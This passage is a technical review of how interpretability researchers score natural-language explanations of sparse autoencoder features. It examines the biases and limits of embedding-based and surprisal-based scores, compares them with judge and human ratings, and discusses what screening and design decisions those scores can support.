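Language models also tend to favor words that have already appeared in their context, which affects surprisal scoring. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) repeats a sentence in a model's context and tracks the probability of the word "located" in the next repetition. The probability rises with almost every repetition. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) traces this to the training data. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a stretch of text, the more likely it was to appear again. Larger models learn this pattern more thoroughly, so a scorer with 70 billion parameters may be more sensitive to words quoted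 in an explanation than a small one.

Psychologists call the effect of an earlier word on a later one priming. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) measures it as the surprisal of a target word after an unrelated word minus its surprisal after a related one. This difference is almost the information value of an explanation, applied to a single token. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) covers another kind of priming, in which a sentence makes another sentence with the same grammatical structure more probable. Shared words greatly strengthened the effect. For two of the sentence types, shared function words such as articles and prepositions strengthened it most, which is relevant because many features are active on function words. According to *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026), repeated words may affect language models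 even more than they affect people.

A rough calculation shows how much one quoted word could matter. Suppose an explanation that quotes "plus" raises the word's probability from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50. The information value of every activating context then rises by log 40, or 3.7 nats. An equally accurate explanation that doesn't quote the word might only double its probability, for a gain of 0.7 nats. Each explanation also changes the probabilities of the other tokens, more or less at random. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token and are independent, their sum over 32 tokens has a standard deviation of 2.8 nats. For two groups of normally distributed values with the same standard deviation s and means that differ by d,

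AUROC = Φ(d / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. The surprisal score is 0.82 for the explanation that quotes the word and 0.57 for the one that doesn't.

Quoting a word is often the right way to explain a feature, though. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a model trained to write explanations, describes a feature that is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. An earlier explanation called it "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that explanation didn't activate the feature. Here, a score that favours shared words would rank the better explanation higher.

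The preference is a bigger problem when comparing explainers that write in different styles. Paulo and colleagues instruct their explainer to summarise patterns and not to focus on examples of important tokens. An explainer without this instruction would probably quote more words, and its explanations could get higher embedding and surprisal scores without being more accurate.

### One token among 32

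When a feature is active on a single word, that word has little effect on the embedding of the whole passage. Suppose the active token's vector has a similarity of 0.8 to the explanation and every other token's vector has a similarity of 0.2. The average similarity over 32 tokens is then 0.219 for an activating context and 0.2 for a non-activating one. If differences in subject make this average vary between passages with a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula above gives an embedding score of 0.60.

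An explanation that matches the theme of the passages can score well much more easily. If it raised the similarity of every token by just 0.05, the score would be 0.76. This could explain why the explanation about movement did well. The calculation is simplified, since each token's vector already reflects the words around it, which can spread the influence of an important word.

Fayyaz and colleagues found dilution of this kind in search models, which scored a sentence containing the answer higher on its own than when the rest of the article followed it. They call this a "pollution effect" and attribute it to the way the models compress a text into one vector. In a harder test, they hid the answer among eight unrelated sentences and compared this passage with a short one that repeated the name from the question but didn't contain the answer. None of the eight models preferred the passage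 with the answer more than 8% of the time. One of them was ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token, so that design didn't solve the problem.

The danger for embedding scores is smaller than that test suggests, because its two passages differed greatly in length. The contexts of Paulo and colleagues all have 32 tokens, so none benefits from being short. Position could still matter, since every model Fayyaz and colleagues tested gave a lower score when the answer came later in the document. The active token can be anywhere in a context, so an embedding model may give it more weight near the start. Sorting the activating contexts by the active token's position would show whether this happens in such short passages.

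Surprisal scoring adds up the gains on the tokens instead of averaging their vectors, so one token can raise the score a lot if the explanation makes it much more probable. But changes on the other 31 tokens easily obscure a small gain on the active token, as with the explanation that only doubled the probability of "plus".

Dilution is probably worst for features that are active on one word regardless of context, because their activating contexts may have nothing else in common. EleutherAI looked for such features in GPT-2 by placing an activating token among 19 random ones and checking whether the feature was still active. These features made up a substantial share of those in early layers.

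Judges can have trouble with such features too. In layer 8 of Gemma, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that is active on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where the judge saw the marked word, but 0.43 on detection. Linking verbs are so common that an explanation that mentions only the verb hardly helps with sorting whole passages. Some of the embedding score's errors on single-word features must therefore come from using whole passages, and would remain even with a perfect embedding model.

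A judge that is shown which token is active can at least follow instructions about it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), another method for generating explanations, prompts a judge not to reward explanations that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. The same instruction would not help an embedding model that is given text without the active token marked.

### Descriptions and their instances

The text most similar to a description is often another description. *Description-Based Text Similarity* (Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example query "an architect designing a building". A good result would be a sentence about Frank Lloyd Wright's design for the house Fallingwater. Ordinary embedding models tend to rank a general sentence about how architects work with clients higher, because its wording and level of detail are closer to the query's.

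Ravfogel and colleagues measured the problem with 201 descriptions and almost 10 million Wikipedia sentences. Three people looked at the top five results for each description, and a result counted as correct if at least two of them thought it fitted. The four existing methods in the comparison found between 1.6 and 2.2 correct sentences out of five on average. One of the embedding models in the study takes an instruction before the text, as Stella does, and rewording that instruction made little difference.

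They then trained a model on 158,000 sentences, for which GPT-3 had written both accurate and misleading descriptions. This model found an average of 3.9 correct sentences out of five. It also did better on a test with near misses, such as a river and a county with the same name when the description called for a river and a town. Its top result was wrong for 31 of the 201 descriptions, compared with 53 for the best existing model.

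This supports the idea that training on descriptions would improve the embedding score. But the descriptions in this study were about events and facts, whereas many feature explanations are about grammar or form. "Logical operators and conjunctions" is even further from a sentence about potato bread than "an architect designing a building" is from a sentence about Fallingwater. Even after training, the model ignored parts of some descriptions. For "The debut novel of a french author", it returned French novels that weren't debuts.

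In other ways the embedding score has the easier task, because it only has to separate 100 activating contexts from 100 random ones, and the random ones are unlikely to include a passage from a grammar book. The more likely problem is that an abstract explanation has about the same low similarity to every context, so differences in subject or style determine how the contexts are ranked. The score would then be close to 0.5 even if the explanation were correct.

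### Explanations with exceptions

An exception can make an explanation more accurate, as in "the word 'stop', except in road signs". But an embedding model may respond mainly to the mention of road signs and rank passages about them higher.

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested how search models handle negation. Each test has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries, one matching each document. A model passes if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which random ranking would do 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times, so it always fails. Most of the models did no better than random ranking.

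van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models:

| Model | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (embedding) | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small (embedding) | 16.2% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large (embedding) | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B (embedding) | 39.0% |
| Random ranking | 25% |
| GPT-4o (language model that reads both documents) | 70.1% |
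| o3-mini (language model that reads both documents) | 77.3% |

Fifteen of the 16 models that embed a text as a single vector scored below 25%. Stella wasn't among them, and newer embedding models may do better. The best language models scored much higher, which suggests that a strong judge would handle exceptions much better than an embedding model.

Training on these tests raised one embedding model's result from 11% to 50%. But the model got worse at ordinary search because it no longer matched exact terms well. The improvement also didn't transfer to queries that exclude something, such as flowers other than tulips, unless the training included such queries. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that embedding models do worse on queries with negation, and introduced training data that covers more types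 of it.

All of these tests compare nearly identical documents. With random non-activating contexts, a model that ignores an exception will often still rank the contexts correctly, because few contain the excluded case. The embedding score may therefore not reward a more precise feature explanation.

### A worked pair

Take again the feature that is active on "stop" only after a negation, here "don't", "can't" or "won't". Explanation A is "The word 'stop'", which quotes the token but is too broad. Explanation B is "The most common verb for ceasing, directly after a negated auxiliary verb", which is correct but doesn't quote anything. With invented but plausible numbers, the scores could come out like this:

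| Context | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Information value of A | Information value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchers who won't stop (activating) | 0.46 | 0.27 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| A singer who can't stop touring (activating) | 0.44 | 0.19 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| A parent's plea: don't stop writing (activating) | 0.41 | 0.24 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| A bread recipe (non-activating) | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
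| A match that ended in a draw (non-activating) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| An advert for a language course (non-activating) | 0.21 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Both methods score explanation A higher than explanation B, although A is the worse explanation. A orders all nine pairs correctly by both similarity and information value, so its embedding and surprisal scores are both 1. B orders five pairs correctly by similarity and seven by information value, so its embedding score is 0.56 and its surprisal score is 0.78.

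B loses partly because it shares no distinctive words with the activating contexts, so its similarity to them is low. Its similarity to the advert is high because both are about language. The context about the match comes close because it is about something ending. In surprisal scoring, B makes "stop" somewhat more probable, but it does the same for every other verb that could follow "don't".

Suppose the non-activating contexts were about bus stops and rain that will soon stop. A would fit them as well as it fits the activating contexts, so its scores should fall to about 0.5. B would score higher only if the embedding model or the scorer were sensitive to the negation. Many embedding models aren't, so B's embedding score could also be close to 0.5, in which case the harder contexts would show that A is too broad but not that B is better.

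### Why broad explanations pass

Random contexts seldom contain counterexamples to an explanation like A. Suppose "stop" occurs in 0.3% of all 32-token contexts and one in 20 of these activates the feature. A is wrong about 95% of the contexts it fits, but a test with 100 random non-activating contexts has a 75% chance of including none of the contexts A gets wrong, so A can look perfect.

A larger sample would contain more counterexamples but would barely change the score. Among 10,000 random non-activating contexts, about 28 would contain "stop". Even if all 28 scored the same as the activating contexts under A, the AUROC would still be 0.999. Researchers have to choose contexts that contain the word and compare them separately.

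Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random contexts can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular setting. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses the "stop" feature as an example and warns that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

Broad explanations score too highly when they describe something that is rare in random text but still more common than the feature. But "plural nouns" should score close to 0.5 for almost any feature, because it fits most passages of ordinary text, including most random non-activating contexts.

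Topics often fit this description. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature for code in the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia had labelled this feature as instructions for web development, but texts written from that label didn't activate it at all. Dart code would probably still rank far above most random web text for similarity to "web development", because most random web text isn't about programming.

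*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that 82% of 722 expert-labeled features shared their label with at least one other feature. Ten features from the same part of one model were all labeled "she". Each may respond to a different use of the word, but all ten could score well because a comparison with random passages would mostly test whether a passage contains "she".

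McCann proposes a stricter test, which compares texts that activate one feature with texts that activate a similar feature but not the first. An explanation that fits both sets equally well would score about 0.5. McCann hasn't run the test and estimates that it would take about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score. Embeddings would require much less, because if researchers have already embedded a shared pool of contexts, each comparison needs only a few more dot products.

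Non-activating sentences that resemble the activating ones can also serve as counterexamples. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that explanations tend to be too broad and that such sentences are better at exposing this. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) inserts tokens into text to test whether features that seem to represent reasoning actually respond to cue words. It tests the features themselves, but researchers could use the same technique to test explanations. For example, they could add "stop" to random passages and use those in which the feature remains inactive as non-activating contexts.

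### Testing for word overlap

The simplest test is to rank the same contexts with a method that only matches words. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, gives a context d a score for an explanation q:

BM25(q, d) = Σ_t IDF(t) · f_t(k + 1) / (f_t + k)

The sum is over the words t in the explanation, f_t is the number of times t occurs in the context, and k is a constant, often 1.2. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of all contexts to those containing t, so rare words count for more. The full formula also adjusts for context length, which makes no difference when all contexts are equally long.

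The AUROC of these scores is a baseline for the embedding and surprisal scores. In the worked pair, explanation A would get a baseline of 1, the same as its embedding and surprisal scores, so matching the word "stop" would be enough to explain both. Explanation B shares hardly any words with the contexts, so its baseline would be close to 0.5, and any amount by which its other scores exceed that must come from more than exact word matches. If the baseline ranked hundreds of explanations in nearly the same order as the embedding score, much of the embedding score's information would come from shared words.

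The word frequencies should come from a large random sample of text. If they came from a test set where half the contexts activate the feature, "stop" would occur in at least half of all the contexts and get a low weight, as if it were a common word.

A high BM25 baseline doesn't mean that an explanation is bad, as the feature for "Hates" shows. BM25 can also score low when the vocabulary is shared, because its basic form doesn't connect "buffer" with "buffers" or "cushion", though an embedding model can. BM25 did very poorly in tests by Ravfogel and colleagues because their descriptions shared few words with the sentences. Explanations that quote tokens should give quite different results.

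Rewording the explanation tests the effect of shared words more directly. Researchers would write two new versions of each explanation with the same meaning. The first would keep the feature's own words and change the rest, as a control for the effects of rewording in general. The second would replace the feature's own words. For the "Hates" feature, it could be "a verb for strong dislike, in film titles". If only the second version scored much lower than the original, the score would depend on the feature's own words.

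The reworded explanations have to keep the original meaning, which a detection judge could check. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection scores hardly change when an explanation is reworded, so a large drop would suggest that some of the meaning was lost. Fuzzing would be a poor check because its scores changed a lot with the wording. Their experiment is the closest published one, but it covered only judged scores and didn't single out the feature's own words.

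With surprisal scoring, researchers can test whether a score depends on words repeated from the explanation without rewriting anything. The scorer calculates a loss for every token, so they can leave out the tokens that also appear in the explanation and recompute the AUROC from the rest. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5, the original score came from the repeated words. For a feature that really is active on one word, the test also removes legitimate evidence, so the result needs the same caution as a high BM25 baseline.

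Another test is to change the contexts instead of the explanation. EleutherAI suggested replacing active tokens with synonyms that don't activate the feature, to see whether an explanation is precise enough, but left this for future work. The same test could be applied to embedding scores. For example, replacing "plus" with "as well as" should turn the feature off, which rerunning the original model would confirm. If the passage's similarity to the explanation barely changed, the embedding was reflecting the rest of the passage.

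Nobody appears to have published a BM25 baseline or a rewording test for embedding or surprisal scores of feature explanations. The closest thing to a keyword baseline is in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which explains GPT-2 features with short token patterns, some with wildcards, and measures the patterns' precision and recall. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had about 0.05 for both. Such patterns therefore describe some features well and others hardly at all, so a keyword baseline is most informative when researchers report it for each feature.

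## What happens when example texts replace the explanation?

A low embedding score can mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the feature's activating contexts have nothing in common for an explanation to describe. Paulo and Belrose distinguish these cases by using an activating context as the query instead of the explanation. If this context is closer to other activating contexts than to random ones, the activating contexts have something in common, and the explanation is probably wrong. The resulting scores agreed only moderately with human judgments when they came from ordinary embedding models, but a model trained for the task produced scores that agreed about as well as a large language model's did.

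Many features may have no coherent pattern to explain. For *DECODE*, three interpretability researchers each labelled about a hundred features of Gemma 2 9b by hand, and a classifier labelled the rest of the 16,384. About 45% of the features fell into a category for activations without a coherent pattern, and only 5% to 9% into the categories for explanations that had missed a pattern. The classifier was often wrong, so these shares are rough. One of the paper's authors also labelled a sample of 233 features with a language model's help, to which the paper applied rules based mainly on existing detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The rules recognised only 10% of the incoherent features and passed 58% of them as well explained. The cut-off for passing was an average score of 0.35, so a stricter one might have caught more.

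### The example embedding score

Each test has a positive query q₊, which is an activating context, and a negative query q₋, which is a non-activating one. It also has a set E₊ of n other activating contexts and a set E₋ of n other non-activating contexts. Two differences in average cosine similarity measure how much closer each query is to its own set than to the other:

Δ₊ = (1/n) [Σ_{e in E₊} cos(q₊, e) − Σ_{e in E₋} cos(q₊, e)]

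Δ₋ = (1/n) [Σ_{e in E₋} cos(q₋, e) − Σ_{e in E₊} cos(q₋, e)]

Paulo and Belrose compute an AUROC from these differences but don't explain how. The natural way is to score each query by how much it resembles activating text, using Δ₊ for the positive query and −Δ₋ for the negative one. A pair is then ranked correctly if Δ₊ is greater than −Δ₋.

Suppose the positive query has an average similarity of 0.50 to the activating set and 0.35 to the non-activating set, so Δ₊ is 0.15. The negative query's averages are 0.40 and 0.34, so Δ₋ is −0.06. The negative query is wrongly closer to the activating set, but the pair is still in the right order because 0.15 is greater than 0.06.

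If all vectors have length 1, and m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the vectors in the two sets, then

Δ₊ + Δ₋ = (q₊ − q₋) · (m₊ − m₋),

and the pair is in the right order when this is positive. In the ordinary embedding score, a pair is in the right order when (q₊ − q₋) · z is positive, where z is the embedding of the explanation. The example embedding score therefore replaces z with the difference between an average activating context and an average non-activating one. Comparing the two scores for one feature is most informative when they use the same embedding model and the same contexts.

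A feature with two unrelated meanings can still score well. Suppose half of its contexts are about food and half are about tax law, with a similarity of 0.6 between contexts on the same subject and 0.2 between all others. An activating query then has an average similarity of about 0.4 to the activating set, while a random passage has 0.2, so the score would be close to 1.

All the activating contexts in a test, including the query, come from the same decile of activation strength, and the non-activating contexts are random. Unlike the ordinary embedding score, this score uses contexts with delimiters around the active tokens. Paulo and Belrose repeat the test with different sets and queries and average the results. Their July 2025 preprint used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model with only 22 million parameters, on 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model.

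Using example texts instead of an explanation removes two of the causes of unstable scores that van der Ben and colleagues examined, the explainer and the wording. The scores still depend on the corpus and the draw of examples. With a small embedding model, it is practical to average over many draws.

### Agreement with people

To get a human score that also doesn't depend on an explanation, Paulo and Belrose used their odd-one-out test, intruder detection. A person tries to pick the intruder from five contexts. Four of them activate the feature, and the intruder activates other features instead. Delimiters mark the active tokens in the four activating contexts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

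Paulo and Belrose took the human tests themselves. In the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, which covers 105 features, their accuracy averaged 64% overall and 78% on the strongest decile. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. So people can often recognise a feature's contexts without reading an explanation. However, they saw only 10 to 20 tests per feature. With 15 tests and a true accuracy of 64%, one feature's score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

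The ICLR version also replaced MiniLM with a fine-tuned version of Stella. These are the Pearson correlations of the example embedding score with other scores:

| | MiniLM, preprint (56 features) | No fine-tuning, ICLR version (112 features) | Fine-tuned Stella, ICLR version (105 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by people | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
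| Fuzzing | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Detection | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The improvement from fine-tuning is too large to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the correlation with people is about 0.69 to 0.85 with fine-tuning and 0.25 to 0.56 without it.

The comparison with language models is less clear. In the preprint, a language model's intruder scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's, far above MiniLM's 0.48. In the ICLR version's table, the language model's correlation is 0.75, slightly below the fine-tuned embedding model's 0.78. Part of this change probably comes from using a different language model as the judge. A separate comparison in the ICLR version gives 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70b and 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the embedding model seems to match Llama but not Claude. The paper's conclusion still describes the embedding score as agreeing less with people's scores than the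 language model's score does, which fits the preprint's figures better than the new ones.

### Was the active token the problem?

In the preprint, Paulo and Belrose suspected that the embedding model was too small and that it responded to the whole context instead of the active tokens. An ordinary embedding model is not trained to treat the delimiters as a sign of which words matter.

The later results support the second explanation much more than the first. The column without fine-tuning probably refers to the unmodified Stella. If so, scores from a model 18 times as large as MiniLM agreed with human judgments no better than MiniLM's did, while further training of the larger model improved agreement considerably. The correlations with judged scores also support the second explanation. The example embedding score correlated most strongly with detection, which uses whole passages, until fine-tuning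 made its correlation with fuzzing, which depends on the marked tokens, the strongest.

For the training data, Paulo and Belrose took about 300 features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, in layer 6 of Pythia-160m. For each feature they built 100 sets of contexts, each with nine activating and nine non-activating examples and a query of each kind. The training makes a query q more similar to an activating context e₊ of the same feature than to the other contexts in the batch. Its loss has the form

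L = −log [exp(s · cos(q, e₊)) / Σ_j exp(s · cos(q, e_j))],

where the sum covers all the candidate contexts e_j in the batch and s is a constant.

The embedding model learned only from features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. This may explain some of its 0.87 correlation with fuzzing, because those features were already easy for a fuzzing judge. The training data contained no human ratings, so the 0.78 correlation with human ratings is the stronger evidence.

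The method also worked on another model and another transcoder. On 50 features of Gemma 2 9b, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with a language model's intruder-detection scores and 0.90 with its fuzzing scores. On 230 features of another Pythia-160m transcoder, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.84. Gemma is the better test of whether the training generalises, since the other transcoder comes from the same layer of the same model as the training data. Neither test included human scores.

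If the non-activating contexts have delimiters around random tokens, as in intruder detection, a trained model could also separate them from the activating contexts partly by the pattern of delimiters. Many features are active on several adjacent tokens, whereas random tokens are usually scattered. Moving the delimiters in activating contexts to random tokens would test whether the model relies on this difference. If the score stayed high, it would not depend on the active words.

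Marking tokens also requires more computation. If a passage activates 50 features, researchers must mark and embed it separately for each one, instead of embedding it once and reusing the result.

### Comparing strong and weak activations

Replacing the non-activating contexts with activating ones from another decile tests whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. In the preprint, the AUROC was close to 0.5 even for distant deciles, except for the strongest decile, where it was between 0.64 and 0.70. In the ICLR version, which used 700 features, neighbouring deciles were also hard to tell apart, and the AUROC reached only about 0.7 for the most distant ones.

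A value near 0.5 isn't necessarily a failure here. If a feature has one meaning and is simply on or off, strong and weak activations should occur in similar text, and no method should be able to separate them. But Llama 3.1 70b did find some differences. Its accuracy was 51% when four contexts came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest, and about 13% with the roles reversed, below the 20% expected from guessing. In the reversed case, Llama may have picked one of the vaguer examples because the strong intruder looked like the clearest case of the pattern. The example embedding score can't show this asymmetry, because swapping the two groups leaves (q₊ − q₋) · (m₊ − m₋) unchanged.

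### The same comparison with images

The method comes from research on image models, where it has had a more thorough test against people. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, started from an experiment in which people see nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. People then choose which of two new images activates the unit more. To automate the choice, Zimmermann and colleagues compare each new image with both sets using DreamSim, an image-similarity measure. In the notation above, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

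p = σ(α(Δ₊ + Δ₋)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant. The score is the average of p over 20 tests. Unlike an AUROC, it rises with the size of the difference as well as its direction.

Across 767 units with human scores, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ones. Because the human scores are noisy, Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. To test the method's predictions, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest automatic scores and the 42 with the lowest in two models, then collected answers from 236 people. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, and the correlation was 0.85. The automatic method made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models.

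The choice of similarity measure mattered as much as it does for text. The correlation for single units fell to about 0.5 with LPIPS and 0.7 with DISTS, both older measures. DreamSim's advantage probably comes in part from its training on human judgments of which images look alike. The fine-tuned Stella is the equivalent for text, and its correlation of 0.78 is close to DreamSim's, although the human tasks differ.

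Images may still suit the method better for other reasons. For many of these units, the activation is an average over the whole image, so comparing whole images makes sense, whereas a language feature may be active on one token in 32. The image test also uses only the strongest and weakest activations, while the text test covers every decile.

The human benchmark has a weakness, however, because people can partly solve it without seeing what strongly activates the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry little information about the unit. People should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. They could recognise what the weakly activating images had in common and reject the new image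 that matched them. This strategy is less useful with random text, because random passages have little in common.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct human test. Three people looked at the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons and chose the set that looked more similar and focused on one thing. The study then compared the majority choice with the set that had the higher similarity-based score. Asking people the same question about two sets of passages would directly test what the example embedding score is supposed to measure.

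Similar examples alone don't make a unit meaningful, though. When Zimmermann and colleagues scored an image network before training, its average score was above chance, apparently because many units responded to colour. An untrained autoencoder could also score above chance on text if some of its features happened to respond to particular words.

### Choosing what the explainer reads

Embeddings of example texts can also help before anyone writes an explanation. The Auto-Interpretability Router, a method from 2026, uses them to choose how much of each context to give the explainer. It cuts a feature's strongest examples into windows of different lengths, from the active token alone to a long stretch of text. It also considers the tokens just before and after, and the words that the feature makes more or less likely in the model's output.

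For each kind of window, a sentence embedding model measures how similar the feature's examples are to one another and to examples from all features. The method expresses both values relative to those of random sets of examples, then gives a higher score when the first is high and the second is low. The explainer receives only the highest-scoring kind of window.

In a test on 500 features of Gemma 3 27b, this method's explanations got slightly higher fuzzing scores on average than those from OpenAI's and Neuronpedia's standard prompts, whichever of nine embedding models was used. The explainer also used about 9 times fewer tokens than with Neuronpedia's prompt and 60 times fewer than with OpenAI's. A second version had a larger lead, but it left out features that were likely to score badly, so its average isn't comparable.

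One feature in the test is active on a slash, but only in "coffee/tea". A slash alone was too generic for the embedding model, so the model selected a short window. The explainer then wrote "coffee or tea, case insensitive", which scored 0.9. With Neuronpedia's prompt, the explainer focused on the slash and wrote "or", which scored 0.45.

The method failed on a feature for "big O notation", which computer scientists use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows. It chose only the active token, so the explainer received a series of Os and described them as exclamations of surprise or uncertainty. The score was close to chance. Single-token windows are a particular risk for this kind of measure. If a feature is always active on the same token, the single-token examples are identical and have a similarity of 1, so only the penalty for generic text can lead the method to choose a longer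 window.

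## Which decisions can the cheap scores support?

Paulo and colleagues propose using the embedding score to iterate quickly on explanations and to broadly separate bad explanations from good ones, so that researchers can refine the bad ones. The separation works tolerably if researchers rewrite or check the explanations they reject. Quick iteration is riskier, because the embedding score can favour the worse of two ways of writing explanations. Paulo and colleagues don't suggest a particular use for the surprisal score, which needs far more compute than the embedding score and doesn't clearly agree better with any other measure.

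### Screening out bad explanations

Suppose researchers discard the fifth of their explanations with the lowest embedding scores. Some of these would have done well on another measure, and the correlation ρ between the two measures gives a rough idea of how many. If both are normally distributed and standardised, the screen removes every explanation with an embedding score x below −0.84. At a given x, the chance that the other measure is above its median is Φ(ρx/√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. Averaging over the discarded explanations gives

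share above the median = (1/0.2) ∫ φ(x) Φ(ρx/√(1 − ρ²)) dx, for x from −∞ to −0.84,

where φ is the normal density. These are the results with the correlations that Paulo and colleagues report, together with the share of each measure's own worst fifth that the embedding screen would catch:

| Other measure | Embedding discards above its median | Surprisal discards above its median | Its worst fifth caught by embedding |
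|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10% | 15% | 57% |
| Fuzzing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Human ratings | 32% | 31% | 34% |
| Unrelated measure | 50% | 50% | 20% |

The table is an illustration, since it assumes normally distributed scores and real scores aren't exactly normal. It also treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, which raises the shares for embedding discards by about one percentage point. The human ratings add more uncertainty because they cover only 81 explanations. The 32% could range from 22% to 44% across the 95% interval for the correlation between human ratings and embedding scores.

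A stricter cut-off helps much more with detection than with human ratings. If researchers discarded only the lowest 5%, about 2% of the discards would score above the median on detection, but 25% would still score above the median on human ratings.

The screen also misses many wrong explanations. Judging by the medians and quartiles from Paulo and colleagues, the lowest fifth of their pipeline's explanations have embedding scores below about 0.54. Roughly 39% of random explanations score higher and would pass the screen. The same calculation gives 17% for a detection screen and 7% for a fuzzing screen.

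The mistakes affect some kinds of features more than others. A researcher who discarded every explanation with a low embedding score would lose the one for the "plus" feature, which has an embedding score of 0.43 but a simulation score of 0.73, along with many accurate explanations of grammar. The remaining collection would over-represent features with a distinctive vocabulary.

Some features also have low scores because their effect on the model's output is clearer than the pattern in the contexts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score is 0.6 because the contexts that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues also found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and intervention scores, so a low score can be a reason to try a different kind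 of explanation.

All this matters less if a low score only leads to a second attempt. Writing an explanation takes little compute compared with judging it, so an unnecessary rewrite wastes almost nothing, as long as researchers keep the original until a judge has compared the two.

### Choosing how to write explanations

Researchers who want better explanations can change the prompt, the explainer or the examples it reads, and then see whether the average score rises. Paulo and colleagues tried three ways of choosing examples, with these median scores:

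| Examples the explainer reads | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activating contexts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Contexts from every part of the activation range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest contexts only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

A researcher with only the embedding scores would have chosen the strongest contexts, which came last on both judged scores. Independent evidence also suggests that this choice would have been a mistake. When Paulo and colleagues looked at the deciles separately, explanations written from the strongest contexts were better at rejecting non-activating text but lost more accuracy on weaker activations.

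The differences are small compared with the spread between features. The middle half of the embedding scores spans about 0.22, eleven times the gap between 0.68 and 0.70. With 500 separate features for each method, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The fuzzing gap between 0.77 and 0.73 is about 3.7 standard errors. Comparing the same features under both methods would be more precise, but the published medians don't allow this.

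The ranking of explainers also depends on the score:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

All four scores put the smallest model last, so the embedding score can reveal a fairly large difference in quality. The rankings of the other three differ. People lead on embedding and simulation, but not on fuzzing or detection, and their lead on simulation is much larger relative to the spread of scores. People may therefore write the best explanations, but their 0.01 lead on embedding is no evidence of that.

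Scoring more features reduces this kind of noise, and embedding takes little enough compute to make that practical. Detecting a true difference of 0.02 four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,130 features per pipeline if the pipelines explain different features. If both explain the same features and their scores correlate at 0.8, about 230 features are enough. But a larger sample doesn't remove the scores' bias toward short phrases or quoted words. If two pipelines write in different styles, scoring more features could make the wrong choice look more certain.

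Comparing autoencoders is harder still. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The size of the differences also depended on the measure, with two types of autoencoder differing by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation and by 0.01 on fuzzing. Neither that study nor the one by Paulo and colleagues gives embedding or surprisal scores for such comparisons, so there is no evidence that these scores would do better.

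### Choosing among explanations of one feature

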